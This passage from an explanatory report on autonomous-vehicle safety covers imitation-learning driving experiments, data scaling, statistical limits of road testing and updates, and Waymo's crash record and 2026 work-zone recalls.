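| Reinforcement learning | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the riskiest 1 per cent of segments, the combination failed 38 per cent less often than closed-loop imitation and 55 per cent less often than plain cloning. It had no advantage over closed-loop imitation on the general test set. That set comes from a different collection of recordings, which may be why some policies failed more often on it than on the riskiest half. The combination also covered less ground, so part of its safety may come from spending less time near other cars.

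The failure rate also depended on the training data. Plain cloning failed on 9.74 per cent of the riskiest segments when trained on everything, 5.79 per cent when trained on only the riskiest tenth, and 7.66 per cent when trained on only the riskiest hundredth. Focusing on dangerous examples reduced failures, but removing too much ordinary driving lost part of that gain.

Random variation was smaller than in CARLA. The 5.79 per cent had a standard deviation of 0.82 over three training runs. But the average can be stable even if different segments fail in each run.

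Even the best result on the general test set, 2.45 per cent, means a failure about every seven minutes. Many of those failures were minor scrapes, so the figure can't be compared with human crash rates, but it is far too high to support a low upper limit on the probability of a crash.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also finds far fewer collisions and road departures with reinforcement learning than with behavioural cloning in scenarios not used in training. In both studies, the reinforcement learning policy was trained in the same kind of simulator used to test it, so some of its advantage may depend on how simulated traffic behaves.

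### Roads missing from the training data

In all of these results except the new-town column, the test scenes resembled the training scenes. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained policies in one CARLA town and deliberately tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns, which the training town lacks.

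Earlier methods had transferred from this town to CARLA's second town with almost 100 per cent success, but on roundabouts two of them had success rates of 20 and 8 per cent. The second town was evidently a weak test, because its roads are laid out much like those of the first.

Filos and colleagues trained several networks on the same recordings and used disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. Each network scores how likely the expert would be to follow a given plan, and the car takes the plan whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three networks score one plan 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, and another 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The car takes the second plan because its lowest score is 0.3, compared with 0.01 for the first.

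The cautious version, which uses the worst score from a handful of networks, raised success on roundabouts from 20 to 42 per cent, on hills from 70 to 88 per cent and on odd turns from 74 to 87 per cent. A version that averages the networks' scores reached 98 per cent on hills. The researchers call the cautious version the "worst case model", but it considers only the worst case among those networks' scores. If all the networks make the same mistake, the car makes it too. The cautious version still failed in more than half of the roundabout trials.

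A separate test of detection used 50 crashes for each method and checked how much the networks disagreed four seconds before each crash. Disagreement gave useful warning, but a single network's confidence did not. A developer still has to choose a threshold for disagreement, and the researchers set theirs by deciding in advance what share of dangerous scenes it could miss.

To adapt, the car queried CARLA's autopilot for an action whenever disagreement passed the threshold, and learned from the response. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of queries. Filos and colleagues warn that the method needs many demonstrations and is prone to forgetting earlier learning, and they solve neither problem. A robotaxi is also unlikely to have a source of demonstrations as convenient as an autopilot that can drive every roundabout.

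Newer policies have not escaped the difficulty. *AutoAgent0* (2026) cites a benchmark called Fail2Drive, which found persistent degradation on matched routes with rare situations.

The experiments above vary roads, weather and traffic, but none moves a camera or replaces one type of sensor with another. Their results in new towns are a poor predictor of driving performance after such a change, because the change can alter the correct response to a familiar image.

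### Choosing what to record

If unfamiliar scenes cause the failures, a developer can try to record a wider range of them. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes three stages of collecting demonstrations for a driving policy. In the first, about seven minutes of manual driving produced a policy that followed the road but crashed in roughly one run in ten. The second stage consisted of several hours of broader recordings. For the third, Kieto wrote a program that lists every starting point on the map, works out which turns the next junction allows, and lets CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. The program keeps a recording only if the car made a turn that was still needed.

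The resulting 448 recordings contain about 3.3 hours of driving in two towns with only two-lane streets. Kieto reports that the policy then drove for hours without a collision, including on a curved multi-lane road in a third town. It sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, although the recordings contain no such recoveries because each began within 25 centimetres and 3 degrees of the lane's centre line.

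Kieto labels these results as observations, not measurements, and proposes the measured tests as future work. The policy also had help that a real car would lack. It received points along the lane calculated from the car's exact position, and the training images showed markers drawn on the road.

The recordings contain no other traffic, pedestrians or changes of weather, and the autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs. Hours of driving without a collision on an empty road are therefore no evidence of how the autopilot would respond to a child stepping into the road. Although the program balanced the recordings by type of turn, 89 per cent of the training examples were of driving straight, because most of each 30-second recording shows the approach to the turn and the exit from it. The error on right turns stayed about twice the error on straight roads.

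Kieto continued training after saving the version of the network that was released. Soon afterward, the error on held-out data jumped to 37 times its previous level and the network stopped predicting turns. It recovered after about ten more passes through the data, and Kieto did not investigate the cause of the failure.

### What falls with more data

Driving companies can collect far more than 3.3 hours, and several studies measure what they get for it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained networks on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations, the largest set being about 30,000 hours. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path followed a power law:

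error = 0.68 × (number of demonstrations)^−0.188

Ten times the data reduces the error by 35 per cent, and halving it takes 40 times the data.

Closed-loop performance did not follow this law. In 100 simulated scenarios, the safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Obedience to traffic rules improved unsteadily. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once the path is roughly right, small further corrections rarely affect safety. They acknowledge that the closed-loop and open-loop tests used scenes built in different ways, which may explain some of the difference in results.

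Targeting a particular kind of scene required much less new data. The researchers kept the total at about 2 million demonstrations but included 2,569 of joining a highway's main road from a side road, up from 643. The error in those scenes fell by about a quarter. By the formula, reducing the average error by the same proportion would take roughly four times as much data of every kind, or 6 million more demonstrations. Targeting helps only with scenes that a developer knows the system handles poorly, and only if somebody has recorded a few thousand of them.

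The networks could also combine skills to some extent. When Zheng and colleagues removed all recordings of steering round an obstacle on a highway, a network trained on 2 million other demonstrations still planned well in that situation, apparently by combining fast driving with slow manoeuvres round obstacles. The test was open-loop, so the network's errors did not affect the situations it faced next.

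*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study at Waymo, which used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. The researchers increased network size, data and computation together. They found that the best use of ten times the computation was to train a network about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. Other vehicles that the cars had tracked were a cheaper source of examples. Ten miles of watching another vehicle taught the network about as much as two or three miles of a safety driver's own driving.

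In this study, closed-loop failures fell steadily with computation, along a curve that flattens towards a constant. If the constant is real, further scaling cannot reduce failures below it. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it comes mainly from limited data, overlapping examples and a simplified description of the scene, in which case better inputs might lower it. They also caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a law. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study by Naumann and colleagues that found roughly log-linear gains in both kinds of test, meaning that each tenfold increase in data brings roughly the same improvement.

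The Waymo result seems to contradict *ChauffeurNet*, where the policy with the smaller copying error drove worse. Baniodeh and colleagues note that earlier comparisons changed the design or the training method, whereas they changed only the scale. Copying error may predict driving quality fairly well when a developer enlarges one system, but poorly when the inputs or penalties change. Even when only the scale changes, the new data has to be varied, or the car may fail like the one that learned to wait forever at a green light.

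It is still unknown whether failures in rare scenes fall as fast as other failures. Baniodeh and colleagues report a single failure count that includes both collisions and trips on which the car made much more or much less progress than the human. The total could fall because the car matches human speeds better, even if it collides as often as before. It could also fall while failures in the rarest scenes stay the same.

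Rare scenes are also hard to score. *WOD-E2E* (2025) introduces a Waymo dataset of 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in total, showing situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving. It finds that the usual open-loop measures often fail on such scenes. For example, a car that puts two wheels off the road to avoid an emergency may be driving well, but a standard score penalises it heavily.

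### What a simulated test can establish

A single experiment can refute a worst-case guarantee. If a developer claims that a driving policy never hits a parked car when it has room and time to steer around it, one simulated collision under those conditions disproves the claim, as long as the simulator models the car's motion accurately.

Success is much weaker evidence. ChauffeurNet's final policy recovered in all 20 of its off-centre starts, but a policy that fails 14 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-20 chance of doing the same. That calculation also treats the starts as a random sample, but the researchers chose them by hand. A test can estimate the failure rate for the kind of scene it samples, but not for kinds that nobody thought to include. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test scenes may tune the car to pass them, intentionally or not.

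Their objection to simulators is harder to answer with more tests. Suppose a developer drives one policy in the real world and in a simulator, and the two accident probabilities agree to within the permitted error of one in a billion. The developer then installs a new policy which, with a probability of one in 100 million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The old policy never did this, so nobody had reason to make the simulated drivers react that way. Although the simulator is still accurate for the old policy, its accident probability for the new one is wrong by ten times the permitted error.

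*Imitation Is Not Enough* examines 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the combined policy's failures, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car had departed from the recorded path. This happened in only 6 of the failures of closed-loop imitation, which stayed closer to what the human had done. Some real drivers would have braked, so the simulator probably made the combined policy look worse than it was. In the example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, by contrast, the simulator makes a dangerous policy look safe.

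Accelerated testing has the same weakness, because it changes how often simulated drivers do dangerous things but not how they respond to unfamiliar behaviour. To check the simulator against a new policy, a developer has to drive that policy among real people for long enough to see its rare effects, which is the testing the simulator was supposed to avoid.

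## Road-test statistics and what survives a software update

A developer can calculate how far a vehicle must drive among real people without a crash to support an upper limit on its crash rate. The calculation does not depend on how the vehicle makes its decisions, so it works equally well for a hand-written program and a cloned policy. But the limit applies only to the version of the vehicle that drove the miles, and developers change their vehicles often.

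### No deaths in n miles

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability p of causing a death in every mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np). For 95 per cent confidence, we look for the value of p that would have made a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Any higher value of p would have made the clean record even less likely. By this reasoning, known as the rule of three, three million miles without a death support an upper limit of one death per million miles.

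In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to set a mileage target for autonomous vehicles. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the rate estimated for the first half of 2026, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance rises to 294 million miles. The same calculation gives much shorter distances for more common events, 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

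The 95 per cent means that a vehicle as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a death. It does not mean that a vehicle that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safer than human drivers. Vehicles safer than human drivers can still fail. One with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 per cent chance.

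### Why another answer is 8.8 billion miles

Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 8.8 billion miles, which is the distance needed to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent when some deaths occur. The 275 million miles is the distance that cars must drive without a death to establish an upper limit on that rate. People sometimes mistakenly quote the larger figure as a stricter version of the smaller one.

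A count of x deaths varies by chance by about √x, so the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. That share falls to 20 per cent when x is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

| Question | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Is the death rate at or below the human rate, if nobody dies in the test? | 275 million |
| What is the death rate, to within 20 per cent? | 8.8 billion |
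| Is the death rate below the human rate, if it is really 20 per cent lower? | 11 billion |

In the last row, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the vehicle is only 5 per cent better than people, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

In 2016, these distances were far more than any test fleet could drive. Commercial robotaxi fleets can now cover hundreds of millions of miles, but their software changes repeatedly over that distance.

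### The same limit in aviation and on the road

Engineers had met this difficulty in other software before they met it in cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one failure in a billion hours, which aviation regulators set for the most serious failures. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also examined trends in past failures, models of a system's structure and evidence of good engineering practice, and concluded that even all of this evidence together could not establish such a low failure rate for complex software. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that a system can be worse than required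 and still be good enough to pass any feasible test.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a version of this for cars. Suppose the probability of an accident in an hour of driving is p, with p below 0.1, and the vehicle drives for 1/p hours. By their Lemma 1, the probability that it finishes without an accident is at least e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent. The proof raises both sides of the inequality 1 − p ≥ e^(−2p) to the power 1/p. For very small p the probability is about 37 per cent, so a test of this length often fails to distinguish the vehicle from one that never has accidents.

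The three researchers want a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate they estimate for human drivers. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. The lemma shows only that a test of that length or shorter is inadequate, so an adequate test must be longer. The rule of three requires 90 billion miles for 95 per cent confidence.

They add that if a single line of the planning code changes, the testing must start again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. If a vehicle's software is updated monthly, even the 275-million-mile test would have to be completed within a month, which would take about 15,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

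### One changed line

The argument for restarting the tests after an update is correct if the developer knows nothing about the change, since a single line of code can disable the brakes. But the developer usually knows something. Suppose the new line runs only at roundabouts, and replaying the recorded drives shows that it would have run in one mile out of every 10,000. The old and new software behave identically in all the other miles, so those miles remain valid evidence. The developer still has to test the roundabouts, but 27,500 roundabout miles without a death would be enough to bound the *added* risk at the human death rate.

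This reasoning doesn't work for a retrained neural network. Retraining can change values throughout the network, which makes its outputs slightly different at almost every moment of every drive. That leaves no large set of miles on which the old and new versions would have done exactly the same thing.

A developer might instead point to a record of steady improvement. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) examined this idea in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, using disengagements, which are moments when control passes from the software to the human test driver. They fitted several statistical models of improving software to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. After they corrected the models' predictions for past errors, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

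Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for showing that a vehicle is safe. The latest update might break the trend, and the forecast would not reflect the change until the next failure, which takes a few thousand miles for disengagements but could take tens of millions for deaths. Disengagements are also a doubtful substitute for accidents, because a developer can avoid them by testing on easy roads.

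### Starting from a partial belief

The rule of three leaves out anything a developer knew before the road test, but Bayesian inference can include it. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate before the test, and then revises those probabilities using the test results. But a record with no deaths contains little information, so the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a probability for every possible death rate of a new vehicle.

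Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Zhao and colleagues work through an example.

1. The assessor chooses a claim to test. Here it is that the vehicle's death rate is at most p, the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.
2. The assessor states a belief that earlier evidence can support. For instance, simulations and checks of a separate braking system might justify 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle meets an engineering goal, ε, a hundred times lower than the human rate.
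3. Out of all the priors that fit this belief, the method finds the one that gives the claim least support after the test.
4. Bayes' theorem then combines that prior with the miles driven.

The least favourable prior in step 3 has two possible death rates. It puts 90 per cent of the probability at ε, the highest rate that meets the engineering goal. It puts the other 10 per cent just above p, because that is where a violation of the claim is hardest to detect by driving. It puts none in between, where a vehicle would miss the goal but still satisfy the claim.

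Write θ for the confidence in step 2. After n miles without a death, confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Before the test, the odds in favour of the good vehicle are 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by about 2.1. Over 69 million miles, the good vehicle has a 99 per cent chance of causing no deaths, which is 2.1 times the bad vehicle's 47 per cent chance. Driving 69 million miles without a death is therefore enough.

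| Confidence in the engineering goal before the test | Miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

The first and third rows are Zhao and colleagues' figures, and the other two follow from the formula. The amount of road testing needed depends heavily on the starting belief. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95 per cent sure of the stricter goal needs no road test to be 95 per cent sure of the weaker claim. The method cannot support any limit lower than ε, however far the vehicle drives.

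Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong starting belief could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They acknowledge that it is an unsolved problem how to justify a belief strong enough for the safety levels people want from autonomous vehicles.

### The cost of one death

The saving disappears if somebody dies during the test. Zhao and colleagues assume that no vehicle can have a death rate below one in 10^15 miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. After one death, the least favourable prior moves its 90 per cent from ε to that rate. A vehicle that good would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle is bad. By the same theorem, the claim then requires about 1.6 billion miles in total, up from 69 million.

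The stated belief was only that the death rate is *at most* ε, so it allows for a nearly perfect vehicle. Allowing for one makes the assessor's result more severe, which may seem perverse. An assessor with evidence that the rate can't be that low could add that evidence and get a less severe result.

### Carrying confidence over to the next version

The same method can use evidence from before an update to assess the new version if there is good reason to think the new version is no less safe. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) write φ for the assessor's confidence that it is no less safe.

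Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, but only when averaging over the possible death rates of the old version. The remaining 10 per cent of doubt could then lie entirely in the cases where the old version is almost perfect. Each safe mile the old version drives makes those cases more likely, so after a certain point a longer clean record *reduces* confidence in the new version. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this by requiring confidence φ whatever the old version's true death rate is, a condition they call unconditional improvement.

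If the old version has an unlimited clean record, the guaranteed confidence in the new one is φ before it has driven a mile. That confidence then grows by the earlier formula, with φ in place of θ. With φ at 90 per cent and the same p and ε as before, the new version needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence. With φ at 95 per cent it needs none, so in theory a regulator could skip road testing for the update.

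The restart argument is therefore too strong as a general rule, because confidence can carry over to the new version even though the count of miles starts again. However, a longer record for the old version can never raise the starting confidence above φ, so the case for an update depends on the evidence that it did no harm.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can trigger a protective action. If the monitor only prevents failures, the new system fails only in some of the situations where the old one failed. This assumption is reasonable for a system that can shut down safely. It is harder to justify for a car, because a monitor that brakes for a shadow may cause a rear-end collision that the old version would have avoided.

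### From winter to summer

Changes in driving conditions raise the same question as changes in software. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven safely in a city in autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. In the paper's example, adverse situations such as rain or poor light make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving. This difference supports 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle is no less safe in summer.

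The assessor wants to show that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, where a scenario is a short stretch of traffic. For each season, the assessor starts with 80 per cent confidence that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the paper reports a guaranteed confidence of 84.4 per cent with no winter evidence and about 89.9 per cent with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. It estimates that the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones as evidence.

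These minimums appear too high. Without winter evidence, the stated beliefs guarantee a confidence of only 0.827. With it, at least one prior that fits all those beliefs gives 0.847, so the winter evidence adds at most about 0.02 to the guaranteed confidence, compared with 0.055 in the paper's figures. The example also uses a failure rate far higher than anyone would accept for fatal crashes, and it assumes the vehicle does not change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

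A change in driving conditions can also invalidate a claim, even if the vehicle handles each kind of road as well as before. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, objects that a single rate per mile doesn't show the mix of conditions. Suppose a vehicle causes 5 deaths per billion miles on easy roads and 100 on difficult ones. If difficult roads make up 5 per cent of its driving, the average is 9.75 deaths per billion miles, slightly below the human rate of 10.9. If they make up 20 per cent, the average is 24, more than twice the human rate.

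Popov proposes estimating a separate rate for each condition from the whole fleet's data, then weighting those rates by how much each car drives in each condition. An owner in a snowy town could then receive a warning that does not apply to the rest of the fleet. Popov demonstrates the method only on invented examples, because the crash databases he examined lacked the necessary detail. Splitting the data also leaves fewer miles for each condition, with the fewest for the rarest conditions.

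### What the log records about a failure

Even without an update, a safety claim can depend on how much detail the vehicle's log contains. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. Unlike a detailed log, a coarse log shows that the monitor failed but not in which way.

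The two logs support the same confidence if the monitor never fails, but very different levels of confidence after a single failure. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. With the detailed log, the calculation requires about 10 trillion further decisions without a mistake to restore 95 per cent confidence in the original claim, which would take 278 million hours of driving at ten decisions a second. With the coarse log, it requires about a thousandth as many decisions.

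The reason resembles the effect of a death on the earlier calculation. A good monitor might have a low failure rate because it almost never intervenes needlessly. A needless intervention in the log makes that explanation very unlikely and strengthens the case that the monitor is bad. A coarse log doesn't show which mistake occurred, so the failure might have been a missed danger and the monitor could still plausibly be good. If the assessor must allow for the possibility that a good monitor never makes one of the two mistakes, a single mistake of that kind reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of further driving restores it.

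An assessor who uses a coarse log can therefore be too optimistic, even with a deliberately pessimistic method. Salako and Muhammad's results apply only between significant software updates, so the 278 million hours would all have to come from one version of the software.

### Is a retrained network no worse than before?

φ is the weak point in carrying evidence across updates. An engineer who adds a second braking circuit can explain from the design why the car should be no less safe, but someone who retrains a network on another month of recordings has little comparable evidence. In the CARLA experiments, even retraining on identical data changed how often the car hit other vehicles. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to remove faults from a learned system may make its failure rate fluctuate without lasting improvement. Some updates aim to make a vehicle faster or more comfortable,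 which does not necessarily make it safer.

An assessor could try to estimate φ from the history of earlier updates, but that requires knowing which of them made the vehicle more dangerous. Each version is replaced before it has driven far enough for anyone to measure its death rate. The uncertainty also grows with each update. If each monthly update independently has a 95 per cent chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that none of a year's twelve updates makes the vehicle more dangerous is 54 per cent.

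One reply is regression testing, in which the developer runs the new version through scenarios that the old version handled safely and blocks the release if it fails any of them. These tests check directly for new faults and can include thousands of dangerous situations that would take years to meet on the road. They give the developer a better reason to believe in φ than the intention to improve the vehicle does.

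The rule of three shows how strong that reason is. If the new version completes a million one-mile scenarios, drawn at random from ordinary driving, with no new failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the update adds at most three failures per million miles. That limit is 275 times the rate of deaths in human driving, although most failures would not kill anyone. Simulation can supply many more miles, but the earlier doubts about simulated road users and about tuning a vehicle to known tests also apply.

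### Releasing an update in stages

The other reply is to put the new version in a few cars first and add more as it accumulates safe miles. Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly a fleet can grow this way. Their "confidence horizon" is how much more driving the fleet can do before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen level.

In one example, a developer is 80 per cent confident at the start that the vehicle has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants at least a 90 per cent chance of no accidents in the next stage. The formula then allows three times as much further driving as the fleet has already completed without an accident. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. These 13 car-months allow another 39, so the nine cars can continue for a little over four months. The approximation holds only for roughly the first 100 car-months,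 and a single accident would remove the developer's confidence completely.

The schedule assumes that the car stays the same. A developer who retrains every month would have to go back to one car every month without convincing evidence that each new version was at least as safe as the last. Staged release therefore still requires φ, but it limits the number of people exposed if the belief is wrong.

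It is also much better at catching common failures than rare ones. Suppose an update goes to 100 cars that each drive 5,000 miles in the first month, or 500,000 miles in total. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, they would have about one reported crash. If the update made such crashes ten times as common, they would have nine or ten, and the developer would notice. But if the update raised the death rate to ten times the human level, there would still be a 95 per cent chance that nobody died that month. The developer might then send the update to the whole fleet.

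## The record of deployed fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test without a death. But no single version of the vehicle drove all those miles, because Waymo repeatedly replaced the software and some of its cars have a newer driving system than others. The record is strong evidence about average safety on city streets. It also includes a well-documented series of failures in an unusual situation, a closed freeway lane.

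### A driver that is only partly learned

Waymo's researchers trained policies on recorded driving in *ChauffeurNet*, *Imitation Is Not Enough* and the scaling study by Baniodeh and colleagues. But these papers describe research models and don't establish what share of a robotaxi's decisions comes from a network trained to copy human drivers.

Other parts of the system clearly don't come from copying human drivers. Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Remote staff can also give a car extra information about a confusing scene. The crash record and the failures reflect the whole system, so they are only indirect evidence about imitation.

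### Injury crashes on city streets

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires from every operator of driverless cars. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary a lot within a city, Waymo weights the human figures towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury count to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police.

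The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says its cars avoided. The 95 per cent intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's count. They treat the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because human drivers cover so many more miles.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
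| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the difference. A biased benchmark is more plausible, but the bias would have to be very large. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

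San Francisco affects the overall reduction more than any other city. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the crashes expected from human drivers. If its benchmark were twice as high as it should be, correcting it would lower the overall reduction to about 76 per cent.

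A robotaxi has no driver to injure and sometimes no passengers, which lowers its injury count. Airbag deployments are a useful check because Waymo's cars deploy airbags whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes with airbag deployments is also 82 per cent. The cars are also newer than average, but Waymo cites a Swiss Re insurance study, made in collaboration with the company, that found 90 per cent fewer injury claims than for recent human-driven models over 25 million miles.

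The benchmark includes drunk and speeding drivers, and Waymo can't remove them because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. But to match Waymo's injury rate, a group of careful drivers would have to crash 5.6 times less often than the average driver. Some people may be that careful, but nobody can identify them from this comparison.

An outside analysis supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, judged for itself which driverless-car crashes a person would have reported to the police. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, it counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

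### When the car behind has to stop

The breakdown by type of crash bears on whether a car that brakes when in doubt gets hit from behind. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404. The gap is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, at 88 against 169. These crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the human ones.

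The figures combine cases where the Waymo hit the car in front with cases where somebody drove into the back of it. The total is still well below the human level, so sudden stops have not cancelled out the safety gains on city streets. The comparison excludes freeways, where stopping is more dangerous. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves round a stopped robotaxi and hits a third car. Police data omit untouched vehicles too, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't measure that kind of harm.

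### Deaths, and one version at a time

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal.

If none of the three was fatal, the fleet's rate of involvement in fatal crashes is at most 1.1 per 100 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. With one fatal crash the limit is 1.75, and with three it is 2.9. By the earlier baseline figures, human-driven vehicles nationally are involved in about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways and country roads. On this measure, a few crashes make the difference between Waymo looking safer than human drivers and only being not provably worse.

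These limits also cover a mix of software versions. Waymo pools the versions, as researchers commonly do for other safety technology, and notes that recent miles carry more weight because the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the following quarter.

Even if the whole fleet runs one version for a month, it drives too few miles to reveal a large change in deaths, though enough to reveal one in injury crashes. Over 17 million miles, human-driven vehicles would be involved in about 64 injury crashes and about 0.3 fatal ones, while Waymo at its usual rate would be involved in about 11 injury crashes. Pooling the data makes such changes even harder to notice. The cumulative reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent in both March and June, although the fleet developed a serious problem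 on freeways between those months.

### Thirteen entries into closed work zones

Waymo opened its California freeway service to passengers in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The first entry into a closed work zone listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, happened five months later, in Phoenix on 11 April 2026. The report lists five more on 19 April. In each case, a car failed to recognise a ramp-closure sign and drove past it into planned road works.

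Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone in May, with police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

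Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

The recall was a software update covering 3,871 vehicles, which Waymo installed between 16 and 29 June. The update helped cars recognize work zones better and gave work zones higher priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned works earlier and to let remote staff do more if a car entered a work zone. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, before every vehicle had the update.

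| When | Entries | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars passed ramp-closure signs | Freeway restriction, then operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars drove between cones | Freeway pause and the June recall |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered lanes closed with cones | Freeway pause and a second recall |

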